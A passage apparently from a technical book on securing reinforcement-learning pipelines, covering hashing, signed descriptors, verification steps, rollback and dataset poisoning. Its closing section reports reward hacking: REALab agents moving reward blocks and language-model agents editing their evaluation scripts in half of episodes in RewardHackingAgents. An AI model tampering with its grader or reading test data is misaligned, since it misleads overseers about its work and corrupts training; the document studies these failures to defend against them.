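The last item in the table is easy to forget. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed reinforcement-learning runs, Verma (2026) advises checking the sample size, decoding settings and answer extractor first when evaluation results don't reproduce. If one version of an extractor reads "4/5" as 4 and the next reads it as 0.8, the reward changes, just as it would with a new judge.

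Hashing a configuration file also commonly misses overrides. Hugging Face's *CLI*, the command reference for OpenEnv, describes a `push` option that sets variables for a published environment and replaces any matching values in its configuration file. One example sets the maximum steps to 100. The file could therefore match its approved digest while the environment ran with other values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks experimenters to record both the configuration file and the overrides, along with simulator scenario files, seeds, and the hardware and software used. Hardware matters because a slow machine can run past a time limit and fail a correct repair.

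Even with all of this recorded, two runs may give different scores. A learned reward model can return slightly different numbers on different GPUs because the order of additions affects rounding. Matching digests show that both runs used the same components, but their scores still need to be compared within a tolerance.

### Judges behind a remote interface

If a team runs a judge model on its own machines, it can hash the weights like any other file. A remote judge returns only text, and its weights stay on the provider's machines, where the team can't hash them. The provider can switch to new weights, a different hidden prompt or lower numerical precision under the same model name, which is only a label, like an image tag. Even if the provider published a digest of the weights, the team couldn't check that the model answering its requests matched it.

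The user can still fix and record a good deal:

- Request a dated model version, if the provider offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest.
- Hash the prompt template, the sampling settings and the code that extracts the score.
- Log every complete request and response, with the time and the model identifier that the service returns.
- Send a fixed set of test answers at intervals and compare the verdicts with earlier ones.

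Anyone with the logged responses can extract the scores again and check whether somebody altered them later. The log cannot prove which model wrote the responses. The fixed test answers give some evidence, but only of large changes. If the judge agrees with the expected verdict on 90% of 200 test answers, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so a fall to 88% could easily be chance. A judge that misbehaves only when an answer contains a rare phrase would pass every round unless the test set included that phrase.

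A team that needs a fixed judge throughout a long run probably has to host a model with downloadable weights, which means paying for hardware and perhaps accepting a weaker judge.

### What identifies a state definition

The agent acts on what it observes, so changing the state definition can change what it learns even if the reward function stays the same. In the leap-year environment, lowering `max_chars` from 10,000 to 100 would hide most error messages from the agent. The grader would score repairs as accurately as before, but the agent would have much less information for making them.

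The mapping from the model's output to actions matters as much. In a driving simulator where 0 means brake and 1 means accelerate, a file that swaps the two reverses the effect of every action. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is the list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters.

Language models also need a tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces called tokens, and a chat template, which adds markers between the instruction, the model's replies and the tool output. Two versions of a template can turn the same conversation into different token sequences. The system in *Train What You Deploy* applies the template once, sends the token numbers directly to the model and records them. It does not rely on tokens rebuilt from the agent's text log, because the agent program may later write the same tool call in a slightly different format. When the rebuilt tokens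 differ from the recorded ones inside the model's latest reply, the system excludes that reply from training. It also gives each session a new configuration directory, so saved personal settings can't add context or tools.

Tokenizer and template files can keep the same hashes while their output changes, because the software that applies them can change and some templates insert the current date. A stronger check also hashes the token IDs produced from a fixed sample conversation with a fixed date.

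For numerical inputs, the state definition includes normalization constants. A typical pipeline turns a measurement x into

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past measurements. The agent sees only z. Take an invented example, an agent that heats and cools a storeroom, with μ = 20 °C and σ = 5 °C. The grader reads the real temperature and pays 1 if it lies between 18 and 22 °C. Now somebody changes μ to 10 in the file of constants before training begins.

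| Real temperature | z with μ = 20 | z with μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | −1 | 1 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 2 |
| 25 °C | 1 | 3 |
| 30 °C | 2 | 4 |

Every state the agent observes is now 2 higher than it should be. The grader's files haven't changed, so their digests match, and each reward is correct for the real temperature. Training may even go well, since the agent can learn that z = 2 is the comfortable temperature and z = 1 calls for heating. The fault appears when somebody installs the finished agent with the correct constants. It then turns on the heating at 25 °C, where it observes z = 1, and does nothing at 30 °C, where it observes z = 2.

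The reward curve would not reveal this change, but a digest of the constants file would, if the approved manifest includes that file. Some training programs update μ and σ continually from new data, so there is no fixed file to approve. In that case, a team can hash the starting values and the update code, and save the current constants and their digest with each checkpoint. Deployment code can then reject a checkpoint whose constants don't match the digest.

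### Container images and reproducible builds

Docker's *Building best practices* uses the small Linux image `alpine:3.21` as an example of a changing tag. The tag might point to version 3.21.1 today and to 3.21.4 three months later. Publishers normally update tags this way, which gives users security fixes, but rebuilding from the same Dockerfile can then produce a different system. Adding the image's full digest, as in `alpine:3.21@sha256:…`, prevents this.

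A single digest can cover a whole image because container images use the manifest structure described above. In OCI's format, the parts of an image refer to one another through descriptors, each containing a content type, a digest and a size in bytes. The image's manifest lists descriptors for its configuration and for each layer of files, so the manifest's digest covers them all. OCI recommends checking the size and then the digest of any content from an untrusted source before using it.

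Some digests identify an index that lists separate images for different processor types. An Intel machine and an ARM machine that use the same index digest will run different programs. A team comparing rewards across such machines should record the digest of the image each one ran.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends packaging environments as images with content-based hashes and recording a version number and the random seeds. OpenEnv's `build` command and sample manifest name images by tag, and an example `push` command in Hugging Face's reference selects a base image tagged `latest`. The base-image option replaces the base image in the build recipe, so it could override a digest pinned there. OpenEnv's deployment validation checks that the lock file `uv.lock` exists, but the reference doesn't describe comparing it with an approved digest.

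Pinning an image gives every worker the same bytes, but it doesn't show that those bytes came from the source people reviewed. A reviewer may approve the Dockerfile, the text file with the instructions for building the image, but the person or machine that builds the image may still add something. A reproducible build can reveal such additions because two independent parties building from the same source should get the same digest. If only one of them added something, the digests would differ.

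Few Docker images can be checked by rebuilding them and comparing digests. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) examined 2,000 GitHub projects with Dockerfiles, of which 1,123 had a Dockerfile that would build. Two clean builds gave identical digests for only 30 of these 1,123 projects (2.7%). Replacing the build times in the images with a fixed time made another 209 (18.6%) reproducible, but the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed. Besides timestamps, the differences came from file order, system logs, caches and compiled programs. The compiled files that Python stores, for example, contain timestamps by default.

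Solarin also gives a small example in which a few edits make two builds match, including pinning the base image by digest, fixing the timestamp and specifying an exact version of the web package Flask. But the example has no lock file to pin Flask's dependencies, so a later build could still differ.

Solarin ran both builds on the same platform, so the study provides little evidence about changes over months or between machines. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) compared rebuilt images with ones the projects had built earlier. Of 1,096 images, 4 had the same files, 70 had the same package versions, and 271 had no version differences at the minor level or above. Most of the differences are presumably harmless, but a digest comparison can't distinguish a harmless update from a planted one.

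The practical approach for training is to build the image once, record its digest and send that image to every worker. The build then needs to be reproducible only for checking the builder. If an exact rebuild isn't possible, a reviewer can use a comparison tool to list the files that differ and inspect them, but this takes more work and gives weaker evidence than a matching digest.

### The cost of hashing large files

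Hashing a grader takes almost no time, but learned reward models and simulator images can run to many gigabytes. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, takes up to 26 seconds on a processor, depending on the hash function. They give the model's size as 8,623 MB, so the slowest hash runs at about 330 MB a second. At that rate, hashing a 140 GB reward model would take seven minutes, and hashing a 1 GiB image would take about three seconds. Either delay hardly matters once at the start of a run that lasts days, but it would matter if the pipeline repeated the hash for every episode. Workers can avoid the repetition by checking an image when they download it and then keeping the stored copy read-only.

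Ordinary SHA-256 is slow on large files because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi that checks models and datasets on GPUs, uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the data into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel. It then hashes the digests in pairs, halving their number each round, until one is left. For GPT2-XL, this means about a million blocks and some 21 rounds.

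A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one contiguous block before hashing would need another 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Gan and Ghodsi's best version uses a table of addresses to read the layers in place and needs only 54 MB of extra memory.

Gan and Ghodsi report GPU speedups of up to 269 times over a processor, with the highest figure for the hash function SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times on the main test GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for it. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52.4 times on GPT2-XL. These comparisons probably overstate the GPU's advantage somewhat, because the processor hashed the data sequentially. A tree hash spread over the test machine's 64 cores would presumably have narrowed the gap. The largest model tested is also small by current standards.

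Training data needs a different method because most training programs shuffle it. For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of individual examples so that their order doesn't affect the total. Sentry keeps a separate total for each supplier and compares it with the supplier's signed value. With batches of 32, checking took 13% of the data pipeline's time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on a processor.

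The total is complete only after the program has read every example, so in a first pass the model trains on the data before the check can fail. A team would have to keep an earlier checkpoint to return to, or check the data in a separate pass before training. Gan and Ghodsi compute an image's digest from its pixels. A version for reinforcement-learning tasks would also have to hash each task's answer key or tests, because changing those changes the reward.

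Sentry protects against tampering in storage, in transit or at the site that hosts the files, until the data reaches GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's machine is secure, so Sentry does not cover an attacker who edits a reward model in memory after the check. A file's digest also depends on the hashing method. The root of a Merkle tree differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same file, and changing the block size changes the root. OCI's format puts the name of the hash algorithm before every digest, and a manifest that uses tree hashes should record the block size too.

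## Signed descriptors and how a pipeline verifies them

A worker machine can use a manifest to check whether its files match a recorded list. A signed descriptor also lets it establish which list to trust, what the files are for and whether a newer release has replaced them. The descriptor combines a manifest with statements about version, purpose and origin, all covered by one digital signature.

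### A descriptor for the leap-year environment

The descriptor below follows the layout of an in-toto statement, an open format for claims about software. The `subject` field lists the files, and the `predicate` field holds the claims about them. The values are fictional, and ellipses replace digests and long type names.

```
{"_type": "…/Statement/v1",
 "subject": [
  {"name": "instruction.md", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}},
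  {"name": "observation.json", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}},
  {"name": "reward.toml", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}},
  {"name": "tests/test.sh", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}},
  {"name": "tests/test_outputs.py", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}},
  {"name": "image", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}}],
 "predicateType": "…/environment-approval/v1",
 "predicate": {
  "environment": "leap-year-repair",
  "purpose": "training",
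  "release": 7,
  "rewardVersion": "3.1",
  "stateVersion": "1.2",
  "builder": {"id": "environment-builder"},
  "resolvedDependencies": [
   {"name": "source", "digest": {"gitCommit": "…"}},
   {"name": "uv.lock", "digest": {"sha256": "…"}}],
  "reviewer": "a.osei",
  "approved": "2026-10-01",
  "expires": "2026-10-31"}}
```

| Field | What it records | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Path and digest of each file, digest of the image | Altered, missing or added files |
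| `predicateType` | The kind of claim | Passing off a build record as an approval |
| `environment`, `purpose` | The task the files belong to and their intended use | Using a genuine descriptor for the wrong job |
| `release` | A number that rises with every approval | Rollback |
| `rewardVersion`, `stateVersion` | Readable versions of the reward function and state definition | Comparing scores from different graders, or resuming a checkpoint with different observations |
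| `builder`, `resolvedDependencies` | The service that built the image, with its source and packages | Images from an unapproved machine or source |
| `reviewer` | The person who approved the release | Approvals that nobody answers for |
| `expires` | The last day of validity | Freeze attacks and forgotten releases |

The `purpose` field helps keep test graders out of real runs. Engineers might test a trainer with a dummy grader that gives every output a reward of 1. The right team could have validly signed that dummy, so checking only the signature and digests would let it into a real run.

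The two version fields are only labels that help people read the record. *LocusRL* found a label that did not match the code that had run, so a worker should always rely on the digest instead.

The names `builder` and `resolvedDependencies` come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how software was built. A dependency entry might give the exact commit that a repository address pointed to at the time of the build. SLSA records need to list dependencies only "if known". The builder's identity implicitly covers the build's communication with caches and control systems, so a team that accepts the `builder` field is trusting the whole build service.

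Anyone who can write the descriptor can also type a reviewer's name into it. The name is evidence of review only if the reviewer signs the descriptor personally, perhaps alongside a separate signature from the build service.

### The format that carries it

The closest existing format was designed for finished models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a way to sign weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes it, the signature file has three layers:

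1. An in-toto statement lists the path and digest of each file.
2. A signing envelope, in a format called DSSE, puts the statement and its signature in one file.
3. A Sigstore bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software.

The signature stays in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage anything. The envelope also avoids most problems with canonical encoding, because the signature covers the statement's stored bytes and the verifier never has to rebuild them. Dhekne's library instead rewrites the manifest as JSON with sorted keys and compact separators, then computes the authentication tag. This works as long as both sides write JSON identically.

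One signature over the whole set also prevents mix-and-match attacks, which Red Hat points out are possible when each file is signed separately. With separate signatures, someone could pair the leap-year environment's current tests with an older `reward.toml` that rewards partial success.

Red Hat demonstrates the format by signing a small language model from IBM's Granite family and verifying it. When Red Hat then deletes `config.json`, verification fails with a signature mismatch.

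Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section for custom fields but list support for it as still to come, so the format does not yet provide a place for `release` and `expires`. A team could write these fields to a file such as `approval.json` inside the environment's directory. The signature would then cover the file, but the pipeline would need its own code to enforce the contents.

The verifying team should also set the list of files that verification skips, and keep it short. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, has the verification tool ignore the version-control files `.git` and `.gitattributes`. This is reasonable for a model, but in an environment, a grader might run or import an unchecked file from an ignored folder.

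### Keys, certificates and identities

Red Hat lists four ways to sign: a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a certificate authority, and Sigstore's identity-based method. They differ mainly in how workers determine which keys to trust and in what an attacker can do with stolen signing credentials.

The simplest way to sign descriptors is with a bare, long-lived key. The signer keeps the private key, and each worker holds the public one. Whoever steals the private key can approve new graders until somebody replaces the public key on every worker. Keys on build machines are especially exposed, as the elementary-data compromise showed, so a team using this method should probably keep the private key on a separate hardware device.

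A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder until a certain date. Workers store only the certificate authority's public key, so the team can replace a signer's key without updating the workers. The authority's own key needs the most protection. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes three levels of keys for an AI provider: a root key that lasts for years in tamper-resistant hardware, model-signing keys that last for months, and output-signing keys that last for days or weeks. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who obtains the root key can forge everything below it. Self-signed certificates are signed with the holder's own key instead of an authority's, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage them.

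Identity-based signing removes the long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. It works as follows:

1. The signer, which may be a person or an automated job, logs in through an identity provider and receives a token.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds this identity to a signing key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
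3. The signer signs the manifest, and a public log records the signature and the certificate.
4. The signer publishes the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the files.

A worker can verify the signature years later, because the log entry's timestamp shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired. The log is a Merkle tree, so the proof linking one entry to the root needs only about 30 digests, even in a log with a billion entries.

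Sigstore argues that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. That seems too strong, because an insider with a valid login can still obtain a certificate and sign, and workers will accept the result. The log adds a public record of the signing, which helps only if somebody regularly compares the log's entries with the team's list of approved releases. The same applies to a thief who signs with a stolen login token.

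| Method | What a worker has to store | What a thief gains | Public record of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Each signer's public key | Signing power until every worker drops the key | None |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's public key | Signing power until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | None by default |
| Identity-based | Sigstore's root keys and the expected identities | Signing power while the stolen login works | Yes |

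A public log also reveals who signed and when. Maruseac and colleagues note that OMS works with private Sigstore instances, which would suit a team that wants to keep its training schedule confidential. Ordinary certificates may be easier to use on an isolated cluster with its own certificate authority.

### The verification procedure

Before checking anything, the worker needs a short policy that specifies who may approve environments, which environment and purpose the run requires, and the lowest acceptable release number. The policy must reach the worker by a different route from the environment, because an attacker who could replace both could add himself to the list of approvers.

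The worker then goes through six steps:

1. Verify the signature over the stored bytes of the statement, before using any of its contents. A missing signature counts as a failure.
2. Check that the signer may approve this kind of artifact. A build service might have authority to sign container images but not reward functions.
3. Check the type, environment name and purpose, then the release number and expiry date.
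4. Recompute the digest of every listed file, and reject any file that the descriptor doesn't list.
5. Load exactly the bytes that passed.
6. If any step fails, stop the run and alert a person.

Write P for the statement, σ for the signature and k for the signer's public key. Let A(t) be the set of signers who may approve artifacts of type t, v the release number, and v_min the lowest acceptable one. The worker loads the environment only if

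Verify(k, σ, P) = true, signer ∈ A(t), v ≥ v_min, today ≤ expiry, and H(fileᵢ) = dᵢ for every i

and if the type, name, purpose and file list all match as well.

Step 2 is easy to leave out when a tool reports a valid signature, but it is necessary because anybody can get a Sigstore certificate for their own address and use it to produce a valid signature. IBM's command for checking Granite models therefore specifies both the expected signer and the identity provider.

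The verification tool can itself be a weak point, since a compromised verifier could accept anything. IBM instructs users to install the tool from PyPI by version number, but a training team should pin its archive by digest.

All the checks have to come before loading, because pickle, Python's common format for saved objects, can run code while it rebuilds an object. Dhekne's library therefore authenticates the manifest and checks the file's size, its digest, and the package versions before unpickling the file. Checking the size first takes almost no time and catches truncated downloads without hashing them.

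By default, the library stops on a bad digest or tag, but if a package version has changed, it only prints a warning and continues. That default suits somebody who loads an old model on a new laptop. In training, a changed package can change the reward, so a pipeline should choose the library's stricter setting. Even then, the library tracks only nine packages, all for numerical work or machine learning, so it would not report a new version of pytest, the program that runs the leap-year tests.

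OpenSSF recommends verifying a model's signature each time somebody uses the model, including when they upload it to a model hub, select it for deployment or use it as input to another model. For an environment, this would mean checking the signature at upload, when each worker starts and when a run resumes from a checkpoint.

Because the pipeline stops when a check fails, an attacker who can corrupt one file can halt training, and so can a forgotten expiry date. If a three-week run starts on 20 October with the descriptor above, any worker that restarts after 31 October will not load the environment. The team can avoid this by signing the same release again with a later date, which also gives somebody a reason to check whether the release is still good. Automatically exempting runs in progress would be more convenient but would remove most of the protection that expiry gives.

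### The gap between checking and use

Suppose a worker hashes `tests/test.sh` at 09:00, the agent works, and the worker runs the script at 09:20. If another program replaces the script at 09:10, the worker runs a script it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The gap may last only milliseconds, as when a program hashes a file, closes it and reopens it by name.

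Dhekne's library hashes files in 1 MiB pieces to avoid holding whole files in memory, so the loading step presumably reads the file from disk a second time. The library locks files during its own operations, but other programs can usually ignore such locks. Dhekne states that the library is not meant to protect against an attacker who controls the file system.

The worker should read a small file into memory once, hash those bytes and run them without going back to the disk, where the file can change after the check. It should also refuse symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, because the target can change too.

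Container images and reward models are often too large for this. The worker can instead copy them to a directory that only the checking program can write to, remove write access, hash the copy, and then mount it read-only in the container. If the worker hashes the copy before removing write access, the files can still change between the two steps. The read-only mount restricts only programs inside the container, so an administrator of the host machine can still change the underlying files. Linux offers a stronger option, fs-verity, which stores a Merkle tree for a file and checks each block as a program reads it, so a later change causes a read error.

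Loading an image by digest ensures that the worker downloads the approved version even if somebody moves the image's tag after approval. The local copy still needs protection once the worker has unpacked it.

This part of the gap can last for years. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and serve new content to everyone who downloads it later. Controlling enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and can cost as little as $60 for one dataset of some 700 million images. The guidance recommends that whoever compiles the list store a hash of each item, and that users discard any download that doesn't match. Reinforcement-learning tasks that fetch web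 pages or packages at the start of an episode are exposed to the same attack.

### Replacement, forgery and rollback

Dhekne tested the library against eight changes to a saved file and its manifest. "Signed" here means the manifest carried a tag made with a shared secret key.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| File altered, manifest unchanged | Rejected |
| Digest edited in an unsigned manifest | Rejected |
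| Signed pair replaced by an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| Pair replaced by one signed with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| File and unsigned manifest both replaced | Accepted |
| Description of the model edited in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Pair replaced by one signed with the shared key | Accepted |
| Older signed pair presented again | Accepted |

All eight results matched Dhekne's predictions. The tests used simple Python objects and checked whether the library behaves as designed, so the even split is not a detection rate. The acceptances are still useful because each corresponds to an attack on a training environment.

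An intruder who can write to the storage account can replace `test.sh` and its unsigned manifest together. Editing only the description is even easier. Changing `purpose` from "debugging" to "training" would send the dummy grader into a real run without changing any digest. A signature over the whole descriptor prevents both attacks if the worker requires one. If the worker treats signatures as optional, an attacker can delete the signature. Dhekne's library rejected the unsigned pair because the test required a tag.

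Any worker that can check a tag with the shared key can also use that key to forge one. Public-key signatures prevent this, but neither method helps if a legitimate signer is malicious.

Rollback, the last row of the table, defeats public-key signatures as easily as it defeats shared keys. For example, release 6 of the leap-year grader might have a flaw that the team corrects in release 7, published on 10 October. If release 6 expires on 31 October, an attacker who controls the download server can keep serving it for three more weeks. A shorter validity period gives the attacker less time but requires the team to sign more often.

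A worker can detect the old release if it stores the highest number it has seen. But many training workers start from a blank container with no stored state, so they would accept release 6 every time. Dhekne lists several remedies that the library doesn't include: trusted version state, counters that can only go up, timestamps from a trusted authority, and an external public log. In a training cluster, the simplest remedy is probably for the coordinating machine to store the number and send v_min to each worker as part of the policy.

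The coordinator could also send the digest of the one descriptor the run should use. Workers would then reject every other release, older or newer, so the run couldn't change graders halfway through. An attacker would have to alter the coordinator's configuration instead, so that file needs the same protection as the environment.

A team that wants to go back to an earlier grader, for instance because release 7 rejects correct repairs, should publish the old files again as release 8. If it lowered v_min to 6 instead, workers would accept every release from 6 upwards, including any the team had withdrawn for a security flaw.

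### When the reference hash is missing

A worker may also find no digest on record. The question of how it should respond arises with a published algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded episodes.

The earlier version of the algorithm has no hash check. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, assume that part of the dataset may be poisoned and that the team also has a small reference set of verified clean episodes. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier gives an episode the probability d of belonging to the reference set, the episode's weight is

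w = d / (1 − d), limited to the range 0.001 to 2

The agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and episodes with higher weights count for more. On four simulated robots, the method kept over 80% of its clean performance when up to 60% of the episodes were poisoned.

The method depends heavily on the reference set. Suppose that 20% of the dataset is poisoned and that the classifier separates clean episodes from poisoned ones perfectly. With a genuine reference set, clean episodes get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and poisoned ones get the minimum of 0.001. If an attacker replaces the reference set with poisoned episodes, the poisoned episodes in the dataset get 1 / 0.2 = 5, which the limit reduces to 2, and the clean ones get 0.001. The poisoned episodes then hold 0.4 / 0.4008, or 99.8%, of the total weight, despite being only 20% of the dataset.

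It therefore makes sense to check the reference set's hash before training. *dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) adds this check as "Stage 0". As the paper describes it, if hash verification is enabled and a stored hash exists, the program checks the reference set against that hash. Otherwise, it computes a new hash from the current reference set and saves it.

Because a missing hash is created automatically, an attacker can easily get an altered reference set accepted by deleting the hash file. The next training run records the altered set's hash as the reference, and all later runs match it. Read literally, the other branch is just as risky, because a single run with verification turned off would overwrite the approved hash with the hash of whatever is on disk. Stage 0 also does not sign the hash file, so an attacker could replace the file and the data together, as in Dhekne's test.

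Recording a hash on first use can be acceptable, because someone has to create the reference once, and if the first copy came by a trusted route, all later changes will show. A safer design uses a separate command that a person runs at approval to record the hash, and the training program stops if the hash is missing.

The text of Stage 0 also tells the program to abort training if verification succeeds and to continue if it fails. A program that followed this would reject the genuine reference set and train on an altered one. The two outcomes were almost certainly swapped by mistake, since the stage is titled "Verify Reference Set Integrity". Pandian and Kshetri report no test of the hash check, though a test might have revealed the error. Anyone who writes such a check should run it on one good file and one altered file, because a check that reverses the outcomes or accepts everything can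 easily pass a test that uses only one of them.

### What guidance and standards ask for

The NSA guidance of May 2025 comes closest to an official request. CISA, the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed to it. The guidance asks organisations to sign each original dataset, and anyone who changes the data to sign the revision. It explicitly includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback and other training that affects a model's parameters. The training program should verify the database's certificate when opening it for a run. If that check fails, NSA and its partners advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database for changes.

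The guidance is voluntary and deals with data. It clearly covers human ratings that train a reward model and less clearly covers test scripts and container images, although a team could treat them the same way.

The guidance also calls for signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. Sharif's proposal, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses a common method that does not meet this request, as Sharif acknowledges. The draft defines a chain of separate signed records for the training documents, the model's weights, compressed versions of the model, its deployment and each output. Every record contains the digest of the one before it, so an auditor can work back from an output to the training data.

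The chain has no record for reward functions or environments. Two models trained on the same documents with different graders could have the same training-data record, even if one of the graders had been poisoned. The weights record includes an identifier for the training run, but this is a label and doesn't tie the record to specific reward code. The draft expired on 2 October 2026, and the IETF treats even current drafts as work in progress.

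OpenEnv, the shared interface for environments, has a more directly relevant proposal, RFC 008. Hugging Face's roadmap describes it as automatic validation that would measure an environment's quality and its contribution to a model's learning. It would make sense for such a service to check signatures too, since it has to examine each environment before others rely on it.

According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, reward definitions can stay in other libraries, so a signature on an OpenEnv package may cover only part of the reward function. A descriptor for such an environment would have to include the digests of those libraries and their settings.

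There appears to be no published standard for signing reward functions. OpenSSF plans to extend its work from models to datasets and then to other machine-learning artifacts. Maruseac and colleagues expect to add metadata including training data sources, model version and hardware, but they do not mention reward code. The existing tools could sign the leap-year directory today, because they hash files regardless of purpose, but they lack an agreed set of fields for the reward version, the state definition, the judge prompt and the intended use. Until suppliers agree on one, a team that buys environments from five suppliers may have to write five sets of checks, and it will not be able to tell from a valid signature whether a supplier left out the judge prompt.

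## Protecting the grader from the agent being trained

When a worker verifies a signed descriptor, it has the approved grader at the time of the check. In many environments, the agent then works in the same container for minutes or hours before grading, with a terminal and permission to change files. If `test.sh` and `test_outputs.py` are already there, the agent can edit them as easily as it edits the date parser.

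Training can turn such an edit into a habit. If all eight attempts at the leap-year repair fail but one also changes the tests so that they pass, GRPO gives that attempt the same advantage, 2.65, as one whose reward an intruder forged. The update makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely, including the edit, even if the agent changed the tests by accident or because they looked wrong.

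Even very rare edits to the grader will turn up in a large run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes reinforcement learning with more than 100 million episodes in four weeks. If an agent altered its grader in one of every million episodes, a run of that size would contain about 100 such episodes, and each one that earned a reward would make the next more likely.

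### Earlier work on corrupted rewards

Researchers described this problem before coding agents were common. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, point out that the standard Markov decision process assumes secure feedback, meaning that the agent's actions cannot affect how the reward reaches it. Building on a 2017 model of corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues, they add a corruption function c. For rewards, it amounts to

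observed reward = c(s′, true reward)

where s′ is the state after the agent's action. If the agent can't reach the grader, c returns the true reward unchanged. If it can, s′ includes the contents of `test.sh`, and the agent's own edits help determine the observed reward. Training raises the observed reward, whatever happens to the true one.

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up and move. An agent trained on this reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving a block changed the reward far more than collecting an apple did. An agent that imitated demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent, trained on advice about the value of individual actions, mostly collected apples but moved a block whenever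 one was within reach. These are qualitative observations from one simple task.

In the leap-year environment, `reward.txt` has the same weakness as the blocks, because the agent may be able to change the reward stored there. Kumar and colleagues note that ordinary simulators keep the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and that careful design can sometimes achieve the same separation elsewhere. A coding environment loses this separation when it keeps its tests in the workspace.

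### An experiment with four levels of protection

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when the grader is a script in the agent's workspace. In each episode, a language model gets a fresh directory with a training script, an evaluation script and data split into training, validation and test sets. It proposes edits meant to raise the test score of a small machine-learning system. A runner program applies the edits, then trains and evaluates the system. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images (CIFAR-10) and judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2). The two language models are TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen1.5 (7 billion).

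The experiment covers two ways to get an undeserved score. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In leakage, the training script reads the test data, so the system learns the test answers before the evaluator tests it. Atinafu and Cohen compared four regimes, which block neither route, one, or both.

The experiment comprised 3,840 episodes. Each combination of regime and model had 120 episodes with a scripted attacker that tries both routes, 120 with a control that changes nothing, and 240 with "natural" agents, whose prompt asked only for a better score. The results in the table were the same for both models.

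| Regime | Source of the score | Training can read test data | Scripted attacks that succeed | Natural episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything editable | Script in the workspace | Yes | Tampering and leakage | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | Clean copy outside | Yes | Leakage | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Script in the workspace | No | Tampering | 50% |
| Both protections | Clean copy outside | No | None | 0% |

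The scripted attacker succeeded in all 120 episodes when a route was open and in none when it was closed. Locking only the evaluator therefore left the leakage route fully open. The untampered evaluation script then computes the score correctly, but the score means little because the system has already seen the answers. A corrected parser left in the version history of the leap-year environment would cause the same problem.

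The natural agents tried to change the evaluator in half of their episodes. Atinafu and Cohen logged no attempts by these agents to read test data during training, but the true number may be higher because the log covers only file access within the main process and can miss reads by other programs that the process starts.

The detectors raised no false alarms in the control episodes. But in the fully editable regime, the reported score differed from the reference score in 11 of 240 control episodes, although the scripts were unchanged. Atinafu and Cohen classify these as inconclusive and suggest wrong labels or small dataset differences as possible causes. These wouldn't explain why no mismatches occurred in the regime that blocked only the test data, where the control used the same unedited evaluator. A trainer that treated every mismatch as tampering would have wrongly flagged almost 5%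 of these control episodes.

Locking the evaluator raised the median running time of natural episodes by 25–31%. Blocking the test data added only a few percent, and both protections together added about 2% to control episodes. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to repeated evaluations and extra trusted checks while the agent works. If that overhead applied to an entire four-week training run, it would take at least five weeks. A pipeline that grades only once, at the end of each episode, would probably have much less overhead.

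### What the hash does and what the clean copy does

In the locked-evaluator regime, which Atinafu and Cohen call `evalhashlock`, a clean copy of the evaluation script outside the workspace computes the score, so edits to the agent's own copy don't affect it. Despite the name, the hash only records that the agent's copy has changed.

The runner needed the hash to detect that agents had tried to change their scores in half the natural episodes, and it needed the clean copy to score those episodes correctly. A pipeline should also hash the clean copy just before running it, since every reward now depends on that file.

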